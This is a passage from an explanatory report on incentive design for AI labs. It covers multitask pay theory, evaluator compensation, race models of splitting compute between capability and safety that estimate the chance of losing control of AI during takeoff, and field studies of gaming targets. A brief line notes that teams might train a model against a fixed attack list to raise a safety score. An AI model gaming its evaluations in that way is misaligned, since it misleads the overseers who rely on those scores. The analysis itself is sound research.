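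*Strategic Shirking* (DeVaro and Gürtler, 2016) gives another reason to keep tasks together. Workers who expect to specialise later may do well at tasks they like and badly at tasks they dislike, to get managers to give them the work they want. A researcher who hoped to move to capability work would have a reason to do safety work poorly. A firm can remove that reason by committing in advance to keep everyone on a mixture of tasks.

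The argument for separate teams is different when their job is to find evidence for a decision. In their 1999 paper *Advocates*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole considered an employer who must choose between two opposed courses of action or leave things as they are. The employer can reward investigators only according to the decision. If a single investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the employer leaves things as they are, just as if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who has found evidence for one side therefore has little reason to look for evidence on the other, since it would cancel out the first discovery. Two advocates avoid this problem because each gains when the decision goes their way.

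In a lab, the capability team could argue for releasing a model and the safety team could argue against it. Each team would have a reason to hide evidence that helped the other, so the arrangement relies on each being able to find what the other hides. It also needs a neutral judge. If the head of the lab gains as much from a release as the capability team does, even a well-argued case against it may have little effect on the decision.

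### Appointing a manager who leans towards safety

Some decisions can't be split, such as how much of a lab's budget goes to safety. For such decisions, Chaigneau and colleagues proposed appointing a manager who leans towards the poorly measured goal.

Their formulas show the size of the gain. Suppose the board wants safety to get half the budget, and the correlation between measured and real results is 0.9 for capability and 0.3 for safety. Suppose also that the costs of departing from anyone's preferred split and the standard deviations of all shocks are 1. If the manager shares the board's view, the best contract pays 0.35 per unit for capability and 0.25 for safety, and safety gets 40% of the budget on average. The best manager to hire would personally give safety 65%. The lab then pays this manager 0.375 for capability and 0.225 for safety, and safety's average share rises to 50%.

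In this example, though, the better appointment raises the joint gain by less than 1%, from 1.195 to 1.2025. A manager who wanted to give safety 80% would be no better than one who agreed with the board, and one who wanted to give it more would be worse. If interviews reveal candidates' preferences only roughly, the lab could easily lose more from a bad choice than it would gain from a good one. Different numbers could make the gain larger.

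A biased manager is worth having only when one goal is measured worse than the other. If capability and safety are equally badly measured, the best manager is one who agrees with the board. Chaigneau and Sahuguet add that agreement is also best when the manager knows nothing the board doesn't. The August paper predicts that the companies worst at measuring a goal will hire the managers who care most about it. In one of its examples, the best-paid manager would personally give that goal 63% of the budget, while companies want 50%.

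### Cash or shares for risk evaluators

Risk evaluators judge whether a model is safe enough to train or release. If they own shares, a warning that delays a release could cost them a lot of money. Some critics of the labs therefore want evaluators to receive cash instead of equity.

Suppose an evaluator has $2 million in shares. A warning would delay a release and reduce the shares' value by 10%, while a disaster would make them worthless. If the delay is certain to prevent the disaster, an evaluator who cares only about money will warn when the chance of disaster is above 10%. At 5%, the expected loss from keeping quiet is $100,000, while the loss from speaking up is $200,000. A cash salary removes this reason to keep quiet, but it also removes the financial reason to speak up when the danger is greater.

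The main objection to paying evaluators in cash is that sharing a financial stake in the company makes their warnings more credible. If an evaluator gives up $200,000 by raising the alarm, colleagues can infer that the danger is serious. They may also be more willing to listen to someone with an ordinary pay package than to someone the company pays differently. Supporters of cash reply that a lab should act on the evaluator's estimate, preferably through rules it set beforehand, and that its response should not depend on how much the warning cost the evaluator.

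Whether evaluators are paid in cash or equity also affects what their silence means. In the example, an evaluator with shares could stay silent despite a 9% chance of disaster. Silence from an evaluator paid in cash is better evidence that they found little to worry about. That seems more useful than stronger warnings to a lab that usually hears no objection and then releases the model. The argument for equity is stronger where managers routinely ignore warnings, but simpler remedies, such as a written rule about what follows a failed test, are worth trying first.

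Paying a few evaluators in cash rather than shares need not cost much. It is harder to decide who counts as an evaluator, since executives who can overrule evaluators usually own shares. Labs could instead pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then give them a very large prize. That would exclude anyone who needs a salary, and a warning that prevents a disaster may leave no proof that it was right.

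### When employers compete for talent

A single lab may not be free to choose the rewards that suit it best. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2014) studies companies that compete for workers whose ability they can't observe. The workers do a measurable task, such as sales, and an unmeasurable one, such as avoiding excessive risks, which they do only because they care about it.

If a company offers talented people a high fixed salary, less productive people will apply for it as well. A high bonus rate on the measurable task attracts mainly the talented, because they expect to earn more from it. Each company therefore moves pay from salary to bonus to attract them, and the bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task. With the quadratic costs used earlier and perfect competition, the bonus rate *y* for talented workers satisfies

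(*y* − *y*\*)² / (2(1 − *k*²)) = (B₁ − *y*)·Δ

Here *y*\* is the rate that gives the largest joint gain, B₁ is the value of a unit of measured output, and Δ is the extra output a talented worker produces with the same effort. The left side is the value lost because the bonus is too strong. The right side is the part of the talented worker's extra output that the worker receives as fixed pay, which a less productive worker could collect by pretending to be talented.

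When both tasks are equally valuable and *k* = 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If talented workers produce only 0.1 more than others, competition raises the rate to 0.71, and they do 0.14 units less of the unmeasured task. If they produce 0.5 more, the rate rises to 0.84. These results hold only if there are enough less productive workers. For the rate of 0.71, they must make up at least about three quarters of the total.

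A company that went back to 0.5 on its own would lose talented staff to its rivals. Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, said much the same about banks to the American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis. Bénabou and Tirole extend the model to a case where both tasks can be measured, but only imprecisely, to explain why firms so rarely use deferred pay and clawbacks, which let an employer take back a bonus if problems emerge later. Each firm would like to use them more, but would lose out if its competitors didn't do the same.

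In their model, the total gain is greatest with moderate competition. A single employer makes bonuses for less productive workers too weak, because weaker bonuses let it pay talented workers less. If the tasks are complements, perfect competition is better than a single employer.

The cited evidence supports the model's claim about pay better than its claim about neglect. Researchers found that when deregulation increased competition in American banking, executives' variable pay rose and their fixed pay fell. That fits the model, but it doesn't show that the executives became less careful. The mechanism also relies on employers being unable to recognise talent. If they could, competition would raise salaries without changing bonus rates. AI researchers publish papers and code, so rival labs can partly judge their ability, which should weaken the effect.

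In the model, capping bonuses at all companies can restore the best rate. It can also make matters worse if companies respond with a more wasteful way to attract talented workers and put off everyone else.

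## Models of a lab dividing computing power between capability and safety

A lab's managers have to decide how to divide its computing power between capability research and safety research. Economists usually model this choice by treating the lab as a single decision-maker. Their conclusions depend heavily on why the two kinds of research compete. In some models they compete because the lab has a fixed amount of computing power, while in others the lab can buy as much as it likes, but a more capable system is harder to make safe.

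### Labs in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on precautions. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), safety is a yes-or-no choice. A team that follows safety procedures pays a cost and moves at normal speed, while a team that ignores them avoids the cost and moves faster. A disaster hurts only the team that took the risk, which is a milder assumption than in most of the other models, where it hurts every lab.

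Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let labs buy computing power at a price *r* and divide it between capability (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). A lab's capability *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B*·*X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A*·*X*ₛ^α·*p*^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is at each kind of research, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with computing power. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ = 1, a lab that doubles its capability halves its odds of avoiding a disaster unless it also does more safety work. If θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

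Each lab's chance *q* of winning the race is its share of all the labs' capability added together. If σ is the chance that no lab causes a disaster, each lab maximises

σ·*q* − (1 − σ)·*d* − *r*·(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every lab loses *d* if there is one. Because σ multiplies *q*, safety and capability are complements in value, so a better chance of winning is worth more when a disaster is less likely. Labs also have no fixed budget, so the two kinds of research compete only through θ.

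Cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. Doubling a lab's computing power for both capability and safety multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the lab starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, doubling both raises the chance to about 91% when θ = 0.5 but lowers it to about 86% when θ = 2. The lab could prevent the fall by buying proportionally more computing power for safety, but in a race it doesn't buy enough. Nobody knows the value of θ, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that there is much less research on how safety grows with computing power than on how capability does.

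Making computing power slightly cheaper for only one lab can make a disaster more likely. A large enough discount brings the chance of disaster close to zero, as long as labs lose something in a disaster, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can use its cheap processors for safety. This result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If greater capability were valuable in itself, the favoured lab would have a reason to keep pushing. It is often safer to give the discount to a lab that is less worried about disaster than to the one with the most to lose, because the less worried lab would otherwise neglect safety more to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many parameter values, but did not prove them.

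### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. In this model, the limit on resources is enough to create a trade-off between speed and safety.

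If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend a larger part of them on speed. This may be because a lab with more rivals gains more from each improvement in capability, relative to what it already expects to win. In the contest formula used by Jensen and colleagues, a lab that raises its capability by 1% raises its chance of winning by about 0.5% if it has one equal rival, and by about 0.9% if it has nine.

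When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, but this effect on the risk of doom reverses at the same critical level. The researchers also think this explains why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development, since a rule that binds every firm would let each one slow down without falling behind.

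*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy an AI system. In the model, the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but some may instead wait to learn from their rivals' experience.

### Adding customers to the model

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that uses its computing power for capability research, safety research and serving customers. A regulator sets the share for each use to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI during a "takeoff period", and the lab has no aims of its own. The period starts when a model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

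In Gan's baseline, the lab gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Its computing power doubles every six months. The takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The last two figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose or assumed most of the others. Gan says they are not estimates.

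Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces all later danger. The danger in any month is

(state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

State risk comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it grows with the time spent at that level. Step risk comes from training a more capable model, whatever the speed. A year of safety research with 5% of the lab's computing power cuts all later danger by about 64%. Tripling that share speeds up learning by only 37%, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns.

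The regulator faces two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab. Customers may lose at most 11.5% (about two months' worth) of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Only the limit on lost services affects the main results.

### Who gives up the processors

A lab can take the extra computing power for safety from serving customers or from capability research. Customers lose services either way, because taking it from research delays better models.

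Slowing research reduces danger by giving safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but increases it by prolonging exposure to state risk at each level. In the baseline, the first effect is stronger. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the second would be stronger, and taking processors from customers would reduce danger more.

The table shows what happens when the regulator moves one more percentage point of computing power to safety, starting from 14.8% for safety and 35.2% for customers. Danger is the total over the whole takeoff period, and a total of *H* means a 1 − *e*^(−*H*) chance of catastrophe, so a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance. Services are measured in the model's own units, and customers may lose 3.61 units in all.

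| Source of the extra point | Cut in total danger | Services lost | Cut per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use its processors afterwards | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

When the takeoff period ends, the lab no longer needs processors for capability research. If customers can use those processors at once, delaying the end costs them a lot, and it is cheaper to take the extra point from customers. If they can't, it is cheaper to take it from research. More precisely, research is the cheaper source when

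√(customers' share afterwards / customers' share now) − 1 < 0.34

If the share is 35.2% now, the break-even share afterwards is 63.5%. Customers would get 95% if they could use all the freed processors and 45% if they could use none.

Whether computing power for safety should come from capability research or from customers depends on the baseline shares. If capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, the lab loses less by taking it from research, however many processors customers can use. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower. If the research share were 73%, the baseline conclusion that the computing power should come from customers would reverse. The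 conclusion also reverses under different assumptions about how much customers value an extra unit of service.

### From 75% to 51%

If customers give up the processors and safety's share of computing power is constant over time, the regulator can raise that share from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The chance falls to 51% if the regulator instead starts safety's share at more than a third and returns it to 5% by about month 15. A simpler rule, 26% for roughly the first year and 5% after that, lowers the chance to 52.1%.

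Front-loading helps because three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable, and knowledge gained early protects against all of it. Customers also lose less early on, when the lab has fewer processors and weaker models. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

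If the starting chance is 25%, a constant share lowers it to 16.3% and front-loading lowers it to 14%. Front-loading cuts total danger by about half in both cases.

These figures depend on a judgment about how productive safety research is. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Front-loading leaves a 58% chance of catastrophe if the pause would lower it only to 50%, and a 43% chance if the pause would lower it to 30%. The limit on how much of their services customers can lose matters even more. If it were 69% instead of 11.5%, the best rule would leave at most a 21% chance of catastrophe.

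### Fixing the share in advance

A lab may have to commit a share of its computing power to safety research before anyone knows how well that research works, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured. Gan tested fixed shares under 13 sets of assumptions about safety research. In the ten sets where safety work does not advance capability, the shares chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed shares chosen with full knowledge.

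The regulator loses so little by not knowing how productive safety research will be because its best choice hardly depends on this. Giving safety a particular share of computing power delays capability and reduces services to customers by the same amount, however productive the research is. The regulator therefore knows in advance which shares keep the delay and the loss of services acceptable, and roughly the same share is best in every case. Even so, if safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the fixed share leaves a 97% chance of catastrophe, though no other acceptable fixed share would do better.

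If safety work also advances capability, the takeoff period ends sooner and customers lose less, so the regulator could have required more safety work. When a fifth of safety's computing power also counts towards capability research, the chance of catastrophe is 58.7% under the fixed share, but a regulator who had known about this overlap could have lowered it to about 53%. The gap is at most 5.9 percentage points across the assumptions tested. It comes mainly from the missed chance to require more safety work, since the chance of catastrophe under the fixed share is almost the same, 58.1%, when safety work doesn't advance capability.

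These comparisons are only with other fixed shares. In the baseline, fixing the share costs almost seven points compared with front-loading.

### A safety share in a race

Devoting a share of computing power to safety does little to slow a race between labs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same model of the takeoff period to three competing labs. Each lab chooses how much computing power to spend on capability research, while safety effort is fixed. A lab that speeds up gets the full increase in its chance of winning but counts only its own share of the added danger.

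When the labs race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers that chance to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, extends the time to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on capability research, so that figure isn't an independent prediction of the model. The 4.1% also depends on the assumptions that safety knowledge keeps accumulating during the extra four years and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

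### From the lab's share to a person's reward

All these models leave out the people who do the work. In Gan's model, a regulator can see how the lab uses its processors and enforce the split between capability and safety. But managers in a real lab could give a quarter of the processors to safety and still promote people for benchmark scores.

Extra processors would make each hour of searching for failures more productive for the research team with a month left before a release. But in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a team that earns nothing for safety results has no reason to search longer just because searching works better. A reward for safety would give researchers a reason to look for failures, but they can't do much if another team has all the processors.

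## Controlled experiments with workers, managers and teachers

Researchers can test whether a reward for one task harms another by changing the reward for a randomly chosen group and measuring both tasks. But employers usually can't see the neglected task well, and if researchers measure it openly, people may stop neglecting it. Economists have got round this problem in factories. They have also run related trials in schools and with students in a laboratory, and analysed a trial that a bank ran.

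### A one-day bonus in Chinese factories

For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran nine trials between 2009 and 2012 at five firms in Fujian, China. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks and wedging parts into clock mechanisms. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5% of the products for defects, without recording who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item and trace it to the worker who made it.

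After a baseline round of three to eight hours, half the workers could earn a bonus for about a day, while the other half got only a letter thanking them for their hard work. The groups then swapped. In one clock factory, workers earned an extra 0.2 yuan for every unit above 700 an hour. The targets averaged 24% above normal output, and the bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

Workers produced about 18% more per hour with the bonus than with the letter, but their average defect rate (the number of defects as a share of all the defects a worker could have made) rose by a third, from 1.23% to 1.63% (p = 0.06).

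Hong and colleagues give a much larger figure, a 72% increase in the defect rate. They analyzed the logarithm of the rate and found a difference between bonus and letter that is significant at the 1% level. But about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, a rise from no defects to 1% counts about 17 times as much as a rise from 1% to 2%. The researchers say their result doesn't depend on the size of the number they added. Still, the raw rates are a safer guide to how much quality fell.

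Almost all of the damage came from workers whose usual pay was a flat hourly wage.

| Usual pay | Output per hour, letter | Output per hour, bonus | Defect rate, letter | Defect rate, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage (64 workers) | 89.4 | 117.1 | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate (62 workers) | 575.5 | 594.7 | 0.123% | 0.125% |

Hong and colleagues suggest that workers on piece rates were already producing about as much as they could, so the bonus could add little. The simple two-task model doesn't predict this, because with quadratic costs a given bonus shifts effort by the same amount whatever the worker already earns per unit. To get the observed pattern, they had to assume that the cost of extra effort rises more and more steeply. If that is right, the first reward for capability causes most of the loss in safety work. A lab whose staff already own shares and compete for promotion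 might then lose little more safety work by adding a benchmark bonus, but only because the existing rewards have already drawn effort away from safety.

Comparing piece-rate workers with flat-wage workers gives weaker evidence than comparing the bonus with the letter, because the firms decided who was on which kind of pay. Most of the piece-rate workers wedged parts into clock mechanisms, while most of the flat-wage workers packed products. Defects were already 14 times rarer among the piece-rate workers in the baseline round, so their jobs may have left less room for carelessness.

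The bonus raised output even after Hong and colleagues subtracted the defects. That may well be worthwhile for a clock factory, since the firm loses roughly the value of one clock when a clock is badly packed. But an AI lab can't subtract a security breach from a benchmark score in the same way.

The workers also knew that the bonus would last only a day. Over a year, customers might have returned faulty clocks and managers might have tightened their checks, or workers might have found faster ways to cut corners.

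The trial worked because defects were common enough to count. The workers made roughly 560,000 items in the bonus and letter rounds, too few to show whether the bonus had doubled a failure rate of one in a million. Applying the result to rare disasters means assuming that people who get careless about common errors also get careless about rare ones. That seems reasonable where the same checks catch both, but more doubtful where the rare failure has to be searched for separately.

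### When the employer can see the second task

Earlier field studies had mostly found weak trade-offs or none, and Hong and colleagues think this is because the workers knew someone could see the quality of their work. Tanjim Hossain and John List had tested a bonus for quantity in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. In Edward Lazear's study of workers who installed car windscreens for a piece rate, anyone who did a bad job had to redo it at their own cost.

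A trial at the *Journal of Public Economics* shows the difference within a single job. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid referees, the academics who assess submitted papers, to send in their reports before a deadline. The referees became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

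Hong and colleagues conclude that an employer who can't tie pay to a task should at least try to observe it, and perhaps publish the results. A lab could do this cheaply for some safety work, for example by having a second team repeat a random tenth of the searches for failures and circulate what the first team missed.

*Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tries to explain why the evidence for the standard prediction, that piece rates lower quality, is so mixed. In its experiment, workers on a piece rate did better work than workers on a flat wage. The paper's explanation is that workers draw conclusions about their employer from the pay scheme. Paying by the piece invites careless work, so workers may infer that an employer who does so can detect it. Researchers in an AI lab are less likely to make this inference, because they know at least as well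 as their managers how hard it is to check a search for rare failures.

### Individual profit figures in a German bank

In the factories, the reward was for a task that managers could already measure. In 2003, a German retail bank instead improved the measurement of tasks that managers had been overlooking. Manthei and Sliwka (2018) analysed the results in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*.

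The bank's branches had about eight employees each, who sold loans, investment products, savings plans and credit cards. Loans brought in more than 90% of the profit. If a branch met its profit target, its manager received a bonus pool and divided it among the staff based on personal impressions of their work. The bank randomly chose 23 branches from groups of branches with similar size, growth and profitability. From July, the managers of those branches could see how much profit each employee had made on each product, and the bank told them to set individual targets and divide the bonus pool accordingly. The managers of the more than 200 other branches kept using their impressions.

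Manthei and Sliwka theorize that a busy manager mostly watches the product that matters most, so employees neglect the rest. The new figures made credit cards as visible to managers as loans. Profits on investment products rose by about 20% (95% confidence interval: 10% to 30%), while profits on loans hardly changed. Total profits rose by about 2% (0.2% to 3.8%).

The effects differed between small and large branches, which the averages do not show. Manthei and Sliwka report logarithmic effects, which the table converts into percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

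| Change in profit | Branches with up to 6 employees | Larger branches |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | −2.7% (−4.8 to −0.6) | 1.6% (−0.3 to 3.6) |
| Investment products | 32% (17 to 49) | 16% (6 to 28) |
| Savings plans | 2% (−40 to 73) | 68% (12 to 151) |
| Credit cards | 3% (−17 to 28) | 12% (−1 to 26) |
| Total | −0.5% (−2.9 to 2.0) | 2.7% (0.7 to 4.7) |

In a small branch, every employee sells every product, so selling investment funds leaves less time for selling loans. Employees there sold more of the newly visible products and fewer loans, and the branch as a whole gained nothing. In larger branches, employees can specialise, so a stronger incentive for the person selling investments doesn't reduce the time a colleague spends selling loans.

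By the same logic, a lab that gets better at measuring safety should expect to lose some capability work where one team does both jobs, and less where separate teams do them. But the evidence on small branches is thin, because at most about seven of the 23 treated branches were that small, although the result held when Manthei and Sliwka left out any one of them. They also couldn't rule out other reasons for the larger branches' success. For example, employees in a big team may have stopped relying on their colleagues' efforts once their own became visible.

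Some employees also seem to have gamed the new figures. The bank announced the change two months in advance. Employees in the 23 branches immediately began arranging about 11% more customer appointments, but profits didn't rise significantly until July, when the individual figures began to count. Appointments made in June also predicted July profits better in these branches than elsewhere (p = 0.046), which suggests that employees delayed some sales. Similarly, if a lab announced in May that it would reward failures found from July onwards, some teams would probably wait until July to report failures they found in June.

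Unlike any AI lab, the bank could also measure every product in euros of profit, which automatically gave each one the right weight.

### Bonuses that the employer may refuse to pay

The bank did better when managers relied less on their own judgment, but Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, found a case where judgment works better than a formula.

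In an experiment in Munich, students played employers and employees for ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner each time, which produced 330 contract offers. The employee chose an effort level from 1 to 10 for each of two tasks, and the employer's gross profit was ten times the product of the two efforts. Efforts of 5 and 5 therefore earned the employer 250, while efforts of 9 and 1 earned only 90, although both cost the employee 50.

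The employer could see effort on both tasks but could write only the first task into a contract. The employer could offer either a wage plus a piece rate for the first task, or a wage plus a promised bonus, and was free to break that promise after seeing the work.

If everyone were selfish, employers would never pay what they promised, so employees would do the minimum on both tasks and employers would earn nothing. With the best piece rate, employees would put an effort of 9 into one task and 1 into the other, and the employer would earn 40. If the employee had worked as hard as possible on both tasks, the two could have shared a surplus of 850.

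Almost all the students acting as employees on a piece rate ignored the second task, as the theory predicts, and paying them a generous fixed wage on top was on average a waste of the employer's money. Contrary to the theory, however, many employers who had promised a bonus paid a substantial one when the employee had worked hard on both tasks. Many employees anticipated this and put high effort into both. Others did the minimum, and some employers broke their promises. The voluntary bonus still did much better than the piece rate overall, and the great majority of employers chose it.

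The Munich and bank results are compatible because the two settings differed in what the person in charge could see and what the measures covered. In Munich the employer knew both efforts exactly, but the formula covered only one of them. At the bank the managers had only a rough idea of who had sold what, but the new figures covered every product. A lab has both disadvantages, since its formula would cover capability much better than safety and the head of research can't easily judge how thorough a search for failures was. A voluntary bonus would therefore work best for the parts of safety work that a knowledgeable colleague can judge by reading, such as the design of a test.

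None of these experiments paid people for both tasks at several relative rates. Nuño-Ledesma's 2025 experiment varied the strength of the reward, but only for a single score. So these studies can't show how large the weight on safety must be to offset the effect of a capability reward. In the two-task model, that weight depends on how strongly the tasks compete. An experiment could estimate it by basing 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of each group's bonus on quality and, as Hong and colleagues did, checking quality in secret.

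### Feedback as an alternative to pay

If paying people for one task draws effort away from another, a lab might do better to give them attention or information instead. The letter in the Chinese factories offers some support for this. It contained little more than a sentence of thanks, but workers on flat wages who received it produced about 23% more than in the baseline round, and the effect lasted all day. The statistical analysis found no rise in their defects. Workers who received the letter before the bonus responded about as strongly as those who received it afterwards, so habits left over from the bonus day can't explain the increase.

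Hong and colleagues suspect that the letter made workers feel that managers were watching. They found no significant effect on people already on piece rates. It is unclear whether a thank-you letter would still work in its tenth week.

Feedback on one task can also push people away from it. Manthei and Sliwka describe a trial by Iwan Barankay with furniture salespeople who sold the products of several firms. When one firm stopped telling them how they ranked, its sales rose, because poor rankings had led salespeople to concentrate on other firms' products. If a lab ranked its teams on safety, the lowest-ranked teams might similarly turn to capability benchmarks, where they looked better.

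The effects of reminding people about their existing pay are less certain. Florian Englmaier, Andreas Roider and Uwe Sunde made the piece rate more noticeable to workers, and output rose. Hong and colleagues, citing a 2014 draft of the study, say quality did not change significantly, while Manthei and Sliwka, citing a 2016 version, say it fell.

### Teachers in Kenya and India

Holmstrom and Milgrom used schools to illustrate the multitask problem, and the trials there ran for years rather than days. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, in *Teacher Incentives* (2010), studied a programme in rural Kenya that gave prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools, chosen at random from 100, if their pupils did well in the district exams. Scores rose on those exams but not on a separate exam that carried no prize. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held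 more sessions to prepare pupils for the exam.

Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, in *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), reported a more encouraging result from 300 rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 of the schools could earn a bonus for improving their pupils' results in mathematics and language. The bonus averaged only about 3% of annual pay. After two years, pupils in these schools were ahead of those in the other 100 by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. The mathematics gain would move an average pupil past about a tenth of the others. Pupils in the bonus schools were also ahead by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies, for which teachers received no bonus.

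As Hong and colleagues note, neither trial found that the reward harmed the unrewarded measures. These measures did not change in Kenya and improved in India, so the trials' results conflict less than they first appear to.

The breadth of the tests may partly explain the difference. Kenyan teachers could raise scores by coaching pupils for a familiar exam, which is easy but helps pupils with little else. The Indian tests included both questions in the usual textbook form and questions designed to check whether pupils understood the ideas, and pupils improved on both. A broad test leaves teachers fewer ways to raise scores without teaching the subject.

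It also matters which skills are rewarded. Reading is much more useful in other subjects than skill at answering one particular exam, because a child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook and understand more of the questions in a social studies paper. Muralidharan and Sundararaman thought this kind of spillover was a likely reason for the gains in the other subjects.

A third possibility is that the teachers had slack. In both countries they were often absent or not teaching, so they could do more for the rewarded subjects without doing less for the others. This can help explain why neither trial found harm, but not why only the Indian pupils improved in unrewarded subjects, since teachers in Kenya had slack too.

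The same reward can also affect people differently. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Roland Fryer and Richard Holden that paid pupils, rather than teachers, for academic results. Low-achieving pupils, but not high-achieving ones, did worse in areas the scheme didn't reward.

A research team with a month left before a release has little slack, so harm to safety work is more likely than it was in these schools. Rewarding capability can also benefit safety, depending on how the team earns the reward. If the team raises its coding score by building a better tool for reading the model's work, the tool may also help to find failures, much as reading helped with science. If it trains the model on problems that resemble the benchmark, safety gains little, just as Kenyan pupils gained little from exam practice. How the team earns a safety score matters too. A team scored on a fixed list of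 known attacks may be tempted to train the model against that list, while fresh attacks written by people outside the team leave fewer shortcuts.

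## Targets in hospitals, job centres and training programmes

In the early 2000s, English hospital managers could lose their jobs if patients waited too long for treatment. That was a much stronger incentive than the bonuses in the trials with factory workers and teachers, and it applied for years in a service where patients can die from neglect. The government didn't choose the hospitals at random, so researchers have had to look elsewhere for comparison groups. The most useful is Scotland, which had much the same health service but didn't threaten managers with dismissal over waiting times.

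### Star ratings in England

The National Health Service (NHS) provides tax-funded care in the United Kingdom through local organisations called trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services. From 2001 the Department of Health gave every trust in England a yearly star rating based on about 50 measures, with emphasis on a few key targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the department published the ratings to shame poor performers, whose managers were also more likely to be dismissed.

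Several key targets concerned waiting. The longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment fell from 18 months in 2000 to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics paper *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. The targets gave little weight to whether treatment worked. Bevan and Hood pointed out that a trust could earn the top rating of three stars despite having a scandalously poor clinical service, and other researchers found no relation between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

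The recorded share of patients who spent more than four hours in a hospital emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was recorded as having waited more than a year for planned treatment, compared with 10% of the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

The ambulance figures help separate the effect of setting a target from the effect of holding managers to it. Since 1996 the government had asked ambulance trusts to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. The department then made this a key target in the star ratings for 2002–03, so missing it now had consequences for managers. By the end of that year even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

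### How trusts met the targets

Some of the reported improvement was false, and some left other patients worse off. Bevan and Hood collected examples from inspectors, auditors, doctors and a parliamentary committee.

| Target | What some organisations did |
|---|---|
| Reach life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Recorded times between 8 and 9 minutes as less than 8 |
| Deal with emergency patients within 4 hours | Left patients in ambulances outside until the hospital could see them in time, or cancelled operations and drafted in extra staff for the period that counted |
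| Find a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission | Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds |
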